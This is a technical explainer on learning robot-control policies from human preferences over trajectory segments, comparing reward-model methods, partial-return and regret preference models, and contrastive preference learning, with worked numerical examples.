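# Training policies directly from human preferences over trajectory segments, without a reward model

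## Segments, preferences and the usual route through a reward model

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a machine to act when nobody can write its goal down as a number. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, repeating this a few hundred or a few thousand times, and an algorithm turns the choices into a rule for acting. Most of these algorithms first learn a reward model, a function that scores every step, and then search for behaviour with a high total score. Since 2023, several research groups have published methods that skip the reward model and fit the rule directly to the person's choices. Whether this is an improvement depends on the reward model's benefits and drawbacks.

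### A robot arm and a drawer

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a set of simulated table-top tasks for one type of robot arm. In one task, the arm has to open a drawer. At each time step the simulator outputs a state, a list of 39 numbers that give the gripper's position, how far it is open, the object's position and orientation, the same measurements from the previous step, and the goal position. An action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper and the fourth sets the force of its fingers.

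A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. When the arm follows a policy from some starting position, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A segment is a short run of consecutive steps from a trajectory. The person compares segments, which are clips of a second or two in some experiments and 64 steps long in others.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs a reward r(s,a), a number for each step. Yu and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, combining terms for reaching, grasping and placing as each task required, and scaled the result from 0 to 10, with 10 for a solved task. Designing such a reward takes a lot of work even for a single drawer task, and it is hard to see where to start for scrambling an egg. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to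 the power t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The return is the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, and the partial return is the same sum within a segment.

The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the arm first takes action a and then follows the policy. Their difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. An asterisk marks quantities under the best possible policy. If the gripper holds the handle, for example, the best policy might have an expected return of 8.0 from there. Pulling straight back keeps the expected return at 8.0, so its optimal advantage A\*(s,a) is 0. Letting go wastes time and lowers the expected return to 7.4, so its optimal advantage is −0.6. The immediate reward of the two actions may well be identical,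 since the drawer has not yet moved in either case, but their advantages differ because advantage also accounts for what happens after the action.

### Fitting a reward to choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the two-stage method the form that most later work follows. They say that Akrour and colleagues had taken the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, with whole trajectories and much smaller problems. Christiano and colleagues replaced whole trajectories with clips and used deep neural networks for both the reward and the policy.

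The first stage needs a preference model, an assumed formula that links the quality of two segments to the probability that a person prefers the first. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With R(σ) for the sum of rewards in segment σ, it reads

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^1)}{\exp R(\sigma^1) + \exp R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))\big)}$$

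The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. Suppose the gripper reaches the handle and starts to pull in one clip, for a total of 3, and waves above the cabinet in the other, for a total of 1. The difference is 2, so the probability that the person picks the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the odds of a win.

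The probability depends only on the gap between the two totals. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.88, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues had to rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero. They also noticed that the formula overstates how reliable people are. As the gap grows, the predicted chance of a wrong answer approaches zero, but real raters keep making mistakes. They therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps any prediction at 0.95.

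Nobody has the true rewards, of course. The reward model is a neural network r̂(s,a), and training adjusts it until the formula predicts the answers that people gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the actual choice:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \log \hat P[\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}]$$

If the person picked the pulling clip, the example contributes −ln 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss. If they picked the waving clip, it would contribute 2.13, and training would push strongly to raise the score of waving. An answer of "equally good" counts half for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. Each answer covers all the steps of both clips at once, so only the fit across many comparisons can determine how much of the credit belongs to the reach and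 how much to the pull.

In the second stage, the learned r̂ replaces the missing reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to achieve a high return. In the 2017 experiments, the two stages ran at the same time. The policy produced new trajectories, raters compared clips from them, and the reward model trained on the growing set of comparisons.

Learning a reward model from human comparisons worked well enough to explain why the approach spread. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as training on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The method did less well on Atari games. The curves for human feedback come from a single run per task, so small differences among them mean little. The stronger argument for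 a reward model is that it saves human effort. Once trained, it can score any amount of new behaviour without asking the rater anything more, and Christiano and colleagues put the saving at roughly three orders of magnitude. A method without a reward model has to save that effort in some other way or use more human feedback.

### Where the two stages go wrong

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and that raters spent their time on very short clips working out what was happening. Their agent never got past the first level of the game Qbert when trained on human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

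The reward model may be wrong. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted learned against true reward for a simulated hopping robot and found that the learned reward missed the underlying structure. They attribute this to the task itself, because the labels show which segment was preferred but not the reward for each step. However, the plot covers only one environment, and a reward model that is wrong about individual steps can still lead to a good policy, because different reward functions can share the same optimal policy. For example, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, prove that replacing the reward with the optimal advantage leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

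Errors that the policy learns to exploit are more worrying. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. A drawer-opening arm could fail in the same way. If early clips rarely show it touching the handle, the reward model may learn to reward being near the handle but not pulling it, and the best policy under that reward would hover near the handle without opening the drawer.

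Collecting fresh comparisons during training fixes this, but the reward then changes while the policy is learning to maximise it, a difficulty that *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, also points out. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still describes the reward-model route as common practice, but adds that it needs extra memory and computation, that the reward model can overfit, and that there is no ground truth against which to check the model.

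Even a perfect reward would leave the second stage with problems of its own. One large group of algorithms learns action values, by pulling Q(s,a) towards a target built from its own next estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state. An estimate that is too high at s′ therefore makes the estimate at s too high, and the maximum favours the action whose value is most overestimated. With fixed data, nothing corrects this error because the arm never tries the action and observes the result. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) report in *D4RL* that value estimates can diverge even when the data come from an expert.

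Policy gradient methods avoid the maximum. They try the policy out, and raise the probability of each action in proportion to how much better than a baseline the subsequent rewards turned out:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big(\text{rewards from step } t \text{ on} - \text{baseline}\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and J for its expected return. The estimate is sound on average and very noisy in any one sample. Whether the drawer opens depends on every later action too, so a good early move before a late fumble gets marked down. Averaging over many trajectories cures the noise, and in the standard versions those trajectories must come from the current policy. Hejna and colleagues give these two difficulties, unstable values and high variance, as a main reason for wanting a method with no reinforcement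 learning stage at all.

### Fixed data, fresh data and behaviour cloning

How serious these problems are depends on where the data come from. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish online training, in which the policy keeps acting and learns from the results, from offline training, in which the algorithm gets one fixed dataset and the policy acts only after training ends. Offline training suits a robot that would break things while it learns. Its central difficulty is distributional shift. To outperform the behaviour in the data, the policy has to act differently, but the data contain less information about what happens when it does.

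Offline preference learning usually uses two datasets, a large one without preference labels and a small one with them. An and colleagues used 100 to 500 labelled comparisons per task. The two-stage method trains a reward model on the small dataset, then uses it to assign a reward to every step in the large one.

The simplest offline method ignores rewards and preferences. Behaviour cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the dataset. Training is stable and takes little compute, but the policy copies bad behaviour along with good. If half the recordings show a robot arm's gripper missing the handle, the policy will learn to miss. An and colleagues show this on recordings from a simulated walking robot, where the BC policy reproduced the behaviour in the lower-ranked of two segments. In *When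 Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) report that imitation does not improve on the demonstrator when the data are poor, while offline reinforcement learning can, and by a wide margin when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. Offline reinforcement learning can also fail badly. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, with BC often stuck at the level of its data and naive value learning prone to catastrophic failure.

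BC can still make many mistakes when trained on good data. Suppose that every recorded action is optimal and that the cloned policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. The bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε, according to a 2011 result of Ross and colleagues cited by Levine and colleagues. If the training states come from the learned policy itself, with correct actions supplied for them, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1. The first is larger because a small slip can take the gripper wide of the handle, into a position that no recording covers, where the policy makes further mistakes.

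An obvious fix is to clone only the segments that people preferred. Hejna and colleagues use a version of this as a baseline. Because this kind of cloning also needs no reward model, a direct method should outperform it. Cloning ignores what the rejected segments reveal, and when both segments in a pair are bad, it still copies the preferred one.

Most of the evidence on whether direct methods meet that standard comes from two benchmarks. Meta-World, which includes the drawer task, has 50 simulated manipulation tasks, all for the same Sawyer robot arm. Its usual measure is the success rate, which is also used in *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version of the suite.

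D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets for controlling various robots, including simulated ones that run or hop, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, and a robot arm that does kitchen chores. Scores run from about 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert, or for an estimated maximum in the kitchen tasks. *AdamO* (2026) still treats these tasks as standard tests.

### What "without a reward model" means

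"Without a reward model" means that the algorithm does not maximise a separately learned per-step reward, though the method may still make assumptions about reward. Although Assmus and colleagues train a policy with no reward model or value network, they still assume in their derivation that there is a hidden reward function and that a person chooses between segments by a logistic rule. Hejna and colleagues also assume a hidden reward, but in their account people judge segments by regret, the distance from optimal behaviour, instead of by partial return.

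A method that works "without a reward model" can still learn something besides the policy. To make use of unlabelled data, An and colleagues train a preference predictor, a network that takes two whole segments and predicts which one the person would choose. Hejna and colleagues used such a predictor in tests with only 100 or 500 human comparisons. They insist that it is not a reward model, because it cannot score a single state and action. That is correct, and it matters for the mathematics. It matters less for the practical case against reward models, since a predictor trained on a few hundred answers can also be wrong, and the policy then learns from its mistakes.

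Engineers can check a learned reward for errors by plotting it against known good and bad behaviour before training a policy on it, as An and colleagues did for the hopping robot. Direct methods also lose this check, so a wrong assumption about how people compare segments affects the policy without passing through a reward that engineers could inspect first.

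## What a human comparison of two segments is assumed to measure

A person who prefers one clip of a robot arm to another might be counting the good things that happen on screen. They might also be judging how competently the arm moves, or guessing how things will go once the clip ends. The algorithm receives only the choice, so its designers have to assume what the person was judging. They write that assumption down as a score f(σ) for each segment, which takes the place of total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, here with a temperature T added:

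$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(f(\sigma^1)-f(\sigma^2))/T\big)}$$

The temperature sets how noisy the choices are. At a low temperature people almost always pick the segment with the higher score, and at a high temperature they choose nearly at random.

### Three scores for a segment

The usual score is partial return. For a segment of L steps, numbered from 0, it is

$$f_{\text{return}}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

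Only rewards inside the clip count. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. They propose scoring a segment by its negated regret, which is the sum of its optimal advantages:

$$f_{\text{regret}}(\sigma)=-\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

A faultless segment scores 0 and each mistake lowers the score. If every action has a certain result, the values of the intermediate states cancel and the sum simplifies:

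$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^L V^*(s_L)\Big)$$

Regret is then the best return available at the start, minus what the segment earned and the best return still available at its end.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall and will crash just after the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Only the scraped car loses reward during its clip, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return, even though the other clip has the lower regret.

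Assmus and colleagues use a third score for SP3O, their method for training online from new comparisons. It adds an estimate of later rewards to the return inside the segment:

$$f_{\text{SP3O}}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-2}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q^{\pi}(s_{L-1},a_{L-1})$$

Here π is the policy that produced the clips, and Q̂ is the person's estimate of that policy's return from the last action of the clip onwards. The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. The formula includes neither the best possible policy nor the value of the starting state.

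### A goal five steps away

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Two clips, each two steps long, start five steps from the goal. The robot moves two steps closer in the first clip and two steps away in the second.

Neither robot reaches the goal, so both partial returns are 0 and the formula gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, even though most people would find the choice easy.

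From five steps away, the best policy collects the reward on its fifth step, so V\* is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The first clip ends three steps away, where V\* is 0.81. Discounting that by two steps gives 0.656 again, so the first clip's regret is 0. The second clip ends seven steps away, where V\* is 0.531, or 0.430 after discounting, so its regret is about 0.226. With T = 1, the formula gives the first clip a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.226)), or about 56 per cent, of being preferred.

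That is still a weak prediction for such an obvious choice, because 0.226 is a small gap on the logistic curve. Dividing the gap by a temperature of 0.1 gives 2.26 and raises the probability to about 91 per cent, while a temperature of 10 lowers it to just over 50 per cent. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so an algorithm that learns the reward can usually leave T at 1 and let the size of the reward adjust. Changing the temperature doesn't help partial return here, because its gap is zero at any temperature.

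The SP3O score depends on what the person expects the robot to do after the clip. If they expect it to head straight for the goal after either clip, the gap is again 0.226 and the probability is 56 per cent. If they expect it never to reach the goal, both clips score 0 and the probability is 50 per cent, as with partial return. A policy early in training may be close to the second case.

The SP3O score and regret can rank two clips in opposite orders when the clips start from different positions. Suppose one robot starts two steps from the goal and retreats to four, while another starts ten steps away and advances to eight. If a person expects both to head straight for the goal afterwards, the SP3O scores are 0.590 and 0.387, which imply a 55 per cent chance that the person prefers the retreating robot. The regrets are 0.310 and 0, which imply a 58 per cent chance that the person prefers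 the advancing one. The rankings differ because the SP3O score is higher when the robot is nearer the goal, however it got there, while regret depends only on how well the robot used its position.

Regret and partial return predict the same choices in one common case, when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The difference between them therefore matters most for short clips cut from the middle of a task, which most of the direct methods use.

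### What people chose in a delivery game

To test the scores against real choices, Knox and colleagues needed a task with a known reward, so they built a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which adds 50, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50.

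The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them the rules through practice games that showed rewards in dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

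The measure of fit was cross-entropy loss on choices held out from fitting, after the best reward scale had been chosen for each model separately. Giving every choice a 50 per cent chance produces a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The three losses correspond roughly to giving the person's actual choice an average probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Some of the remaining error may be noise that no model could predict.

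A second test did not depend on the exact regret formula. The researchers checked whether, among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, the change in V\* between the start and end of each segment still affected the choice. It did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is better evidence against pure partial return than the difference in loss, because a model that counts only the rewards within a segment cannot explain it.

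The regret model's practical advantage was smaller. Knox and colleagues split the choices into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward function from each. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. From about 180 comparisons upwards, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model led to policies worse than random driving.

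An important limitation of the game as a test of regret is that the van's moves always have the same result, so regret ranks routes from a given starting square by what they earned and where they ended up. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat judging decisions and judging expected outcomes as two separate preference models, and point out that the 2022 data cannot distinguish them. The second model, which they call change in expected return, credits a segment for its rewards and for any improvement in V\* between its start and end, even when these come from luck.

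### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also give a non-psychological argument for regret, based on whether a preference model is identifiable. Their definition assumes that the model generates infinitely many preferences for every possible pair of segments of a given length. The model is identifiable if every reward function and discount factor that best fit those preferences have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward and discount. The fitted reward need not equal the true reward.

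Regret meets this standard because ranking segments by regret reveals which actions are optimal in each state. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only segments made entirely of optimal actions reach it, so those segments rank highest. This holds whether or not the answers contain noise.

Partial return can fail in three ways, the first of which involves chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, but if the prize were 9, the safe action would be better. Without noise, comparisons by partial return rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss in both cases, so they can't show which action is better. Noise in the answers can help, because the frequency of each answer reveals how large the gaps in return are.

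Noise in the comparisons does not help identify the reward function when a task can end early. If every step has a reward of −1, the best policy reaches the destination quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, each step has a reward of +1 and the best policy avoids arriving at all. Yet the difference in partial return between two segments of equal length is unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions. The last failure occurs when segments are a single step long. Discounting then has no effect on partial return, so the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor γ.

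These results describe how much we could learn from a set of answers if people followed the model exactly. They give a reason to want people to follow the regret model, but they are not evidence that people do.

### Fitting regret-based choices as if they were return-based

Most reward-model methods assume that people choose between segments by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what these methods learn if people choose by regret instead.

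Both models add up a number for each step and compare the totals. Training is also the same for both and finds the per-step numbers that best fit the choices. If the choices come from regret, those numbers approximate the optimal advantage A\*. The method then uses them as rewards for reinforcement learning.

With a perfect fit, this mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so a policy's total is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only by acting optimally at every step. This is why the mistake leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which Hejna and colleagues also prove. The discount factor no longer affects that policy.

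Using the fitted advantages as the reward can even make learning easier. In the goal example, the true reward is 0 until the robot arrives, but the advantage of the first step in the wrong direction is already −0.125, so the robot gets a signal immediately. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward. However, the reinforcement learning stage is unnecessary, because once the advantages are known, the policy can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. This idea is close to contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues derive from the regret model.

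Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the fitted advantages, so all of them may be too high or too low by the same amount. This does not affect a policy that picks the highest advantage in each state, but an algorithm that adds the advantages up can go badly wrong. If they are too high, the agent may find a loop of states with a positive total and repeat it forever instead of finishing the task. If they are too low, every extra step lowers the total, and the agent may hurry to end the task even when it should continue.

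In 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that the two ways of using the fitted advantages performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. They also found a partial remedy. Extending segments past the end of the task with dummy steps that give no reward moves the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to 0.

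The analysis plausibly explains why methods built on partial return work as well as they do even if people judge by regret. It does not establish that people judge by regret, because a computer generated all the choices from the regret formula. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on partial return, since the bias towards or away from finishing a task often remains even with the dummy steps.

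### Whether people can judge regret

A person would have to know the best action in every state to calculate regret exactly. Assmus and colleagues object that people often do not, because in a complicated environment they would need to understand how the world responds to any action, including actions the robot never tries. To estimate the SP3O score, a person needs only a sense of how the policy shown in the clips will continue to act, and watching the clips helps with that.

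In 2022, Knox and colleagues listed the ability to recognise optimal segments as an assumption of their regret model, and they expected it to hold less well where people lack expertise. They noted that imitation learning often relies on a similar assumption, that people can demonstrate nearly optimal behaviour. They designed their delivery game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most squares. Regret still fitted people's choices better than partial return did, so people do not need perfect knowledge for regret to be the better approximation.

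In another reply, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that people in their experiments who had no training in any preference model already tended to compare segments by regret. They suggest that people approximate regret intuitively, without calculating it.

Both replies are partly convincing, but they rest on experiments in small grid worlds, where the researchers first taught participants the rules and the reward. Robot arm movements are harder to judge, because an onlooker can see whether the gripper is approaching a drawer handle but can hardly tell whether it used the best finger force on the way. A model that fits people's choices better than partial return also doesn't show that people have the optimal policy in mind. Someone who only noticed the van getting closer to its destination would make many of the same choices.

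Assmus and colleagues' alternative has less human evidence to support it. In their robot experiments, they simulated preferences from the environment's true reward and replaced the person's estimate with the reward the robot earned later in the same run. The experiments therefore test the algorithm, but not whether people can make the estimate. A similar model, the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy (2024), also drops the assumption of an optimal policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave that model to future work.

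The difference between partial return and regret is clearer when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket gets a high partial return, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision on average. Regret depends on the quality of that decision, regardless of the win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge segments either way, depending on their training and how they are asked.

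### Changing how people choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested that suspicion by randomly assigning people to different versions of the delivery experiment. In the first test, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Both displays moved choices significantly towards the displayed number, although nobody told participants to use it. A real project could not show people these numbers, because calculating either one requires the true reward.

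In a small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, five volunteers compared segments with each segment's total reward shown above the clip. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is weak evidence against the assumption that preferences depend only on partial return. It does not test whether they depend on regret, since a movement can look clumsy without being a bad decision.

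Training the people who compare segments is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants, in groups of ten, to work out either partial return or regret and to choose accordingly. Both kinds of training shifted choices in the intended direction. The learned rewards were better after training in regret but worse after training in partial return, which the researchers attribute to the partial return model's identifiability problems.

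People trained on the delivery game were then tested on a different one, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not, and the participants trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Even so, the untrained group's choices matched regret more closely than the choices of people trained in partial return matched partial return, so people may find regret easier to follow by instinct than by instruction.

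The simplest change is to reword the question. In the delivery game, with nine people in each group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return, compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" shifted choices slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Both wordings still led to better learned rewards when the learning algorithm assumed the matching preference model.

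The researchers found the effect of wording harder to control once they added tunnels that send the van to a random exit. They asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to draw attention to expected outcomes, but the significant shift was towards regret. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these experiments could easily miss modest effects, and the weak result for the decision-making question does not show that such a question is useless. A question about immediate results is the clearer risk for a method that assumes regret, because it draws choices towards a different score from the one in the method's loss function.

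## Contrastive preference learning: replacing the advantage with the policy

Regret depends on the optimal policy, which the algorithm does not have. The first regret-based algorithms searched for a reward function instead, but every change to the reward changes the optimal policy and therefore the regret of every segment in the dataset. Hejna and colleagues call those algorithms brittle and point out that researchers had tested them only in simple grid worlds. Their method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), uses a relation from reinforcement learning theory to write the optimal advantage of an action as the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy. The formula for the person's choices then contains only that policy, which supervised training can fit.

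### Reward plus entropy

The relation holds for a slightly different goal from the usual one. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The term −log π(a|s) is large when the policy takes an unlikely action. Its average in a state is the policy's entropy there, which is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. The number α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

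*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) uses this entropy bonus for reasons unrelated to human feedback. A policy that learns several ways of doing a task explores better and is a better starting point for learning related tasks. CPL needs the bonus because it scores actions by the logarithm of their probability. If the state contains all the relevant information, the ordinary objective always has an optimal policy that takes one action with certainty. Every other action then has probability 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so a slightly clumsy action and a disastrous one would get the same score. With the bonus, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, and gives worse actions less.

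Let Q\*(s,a) and V\*(s) now stand for "soft" values, which count future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. In any one state, the optimal policy has the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big(Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This requires Q\*(s,a) − α log π\*(a|s) to be the same number for every action. The average of a number that never varies is the number itself, and the average here is V\*(s) by definition. Rearranging gives the relation that CPL uses:

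$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

Suppose the gripper holding the drawer handle can only pull or let go, and these actions have soft values of 8.0 and 7.4. With α = 1, the optimal policy pulls with probability 0.65 and lets go with probability 0.35, and the logarithms of these probabilities give advantages of −0.44 and −1.04. With α = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002, and the advantages are nearly 0 and −0.6, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The gap between the advantages is 0.6 in both cases.

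The soft advantage therefore differs slightly from the quantity that the delivery-game experiments tested on people. Suppose the arm makes a faultless move in each of two one-step clips. It had only one good move in the first clip and ten equally good ones in the second. Both clips have an ordinary regret of 0. In the soft version with α = 1, the ten moves share the probability, so the move in the second clip scores ln 0.1, or −2.3, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 91 per cent of the time. With α = 0.1, it predicts 56 per cent. People seem unlikely to mark a move down for having good alternatives, so a small α fits the original idea of regret better.

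The relation is also exact only for the optimal policy itself. When Hejna and colleagues needed advantages for their computer-generated preferences, they trained a policy that always succeeded at the task and estimated its advantages in several ways, including as α log π. The estimates differed, although in theory they should have agreed. Instead of α log π, they chose a method based on rewards and state values because it usually agreed best with the others.

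### The loss on a pair of segments

Write S_π(σ) for the discounted sum of the log-probabilities that a policy π gives to the actions in a segment:

$$S_\pi(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

Substituting α log π\* for the advantage in the regret preference model, with the model's own temperature T set to 1, gives

$$P[\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha\,[S_{\pi^*}(\sigma^+)-S_{\pi^*}(\sigma^-)]\big)}$$

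where σ⁺ is the segment that the person chose and σ⁻ the one they rejected. Nobody knows π\*, so CPL puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place and adjusts it until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. The loss is the same cross-entropy that reward models use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi_\theta)=-\sum\log P_{\pi_\theta}[\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-]$$

The loss contains no reward or value function, and minimising it requires no reinforcement learning stage. It depends only on the probabilities the current policy assigns to the actions in the dataset, so the policy never needs to act during training and the segments can come from any source. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adopts CPL because CPL's training is purely supervised. If the objective penalises distance from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy, the log-probability becomes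 the log-ratio of the learned policy to the reference policy, as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) sets out.

When α = γ = 1 in the formula, each segment's weight is the product of its actions' probabilities under the policy, because adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The predicted probability that the chosen segment is preferred is its weight divided by the two segments' combined weight.

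Suppose each segment has two steps and the segments pass through different states. The policy gives the preferred actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, with a product of 0.20, and the rejected actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, with a product of 0.30. The policy therefore favours the rejected segment. The predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.916. If an update then raises the probabilities of the preferred actions to 0.7 and 0.6 and lowers those of the rejected actions to 0.3 and 0.4, the products become 0.42 and 0.12. The predicted probability rises to 0.42/0.54 = 0.78, and the loss falls to 0.251.

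| | Preferred actions | Rejected actions | Prediction, α = 1 | Loss, α = 1 | Prediction, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.49 |
| After | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.251 | 0.53 |

With a smaller α, the same policy implies a much weaker preference. After the update, the preferred segment is 3.5 times as probable as the rejected one. With α = 0.1, the odds are 3.5 to the power 0.1, or 1.13, and the predicted preference probability is only 0.53. Raising it back to 0.78 would require the preferred segment to be about 276,000 times as probable as the rejected one. Over two steps, each preferred action would have to be roughly 500 times as probable as its rejected counterpart, making the policy nearly deterministic. Over 64 steps, a ratio of about 1.22 per step is enough. Hejna and colleagues used α = 0.1 with 64-step segments in their Meta-World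 experiments, so the setting was much less extreme there than in the two-step example.

### What one update changes

The gradient of the loss for one comparison shows how training moves the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\,(1-P)\Big[\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+|s_t^+)-\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-|s_t^-)\Big]$$

A training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the probability of every action in the preferred segment and lowers that of every action in the rejected one. The factor 1 − P is the probability that the formula assigned to the wrong answer. In the example it falls from 0.60 before the update to 0.22 after it, so a comparison that the policy already predicts well has little further effect. Behaviour cloning on the preferred segments would use only the first sum and weight every comparison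 equally, however well the policy already fitted it.

The terms in the sums also appear in the policy gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning. The weight on each action there comes from the rewards that followed it in a fresh trial, which makes the estimate very noisy, whereas in CPL it comes from a recorded choice.

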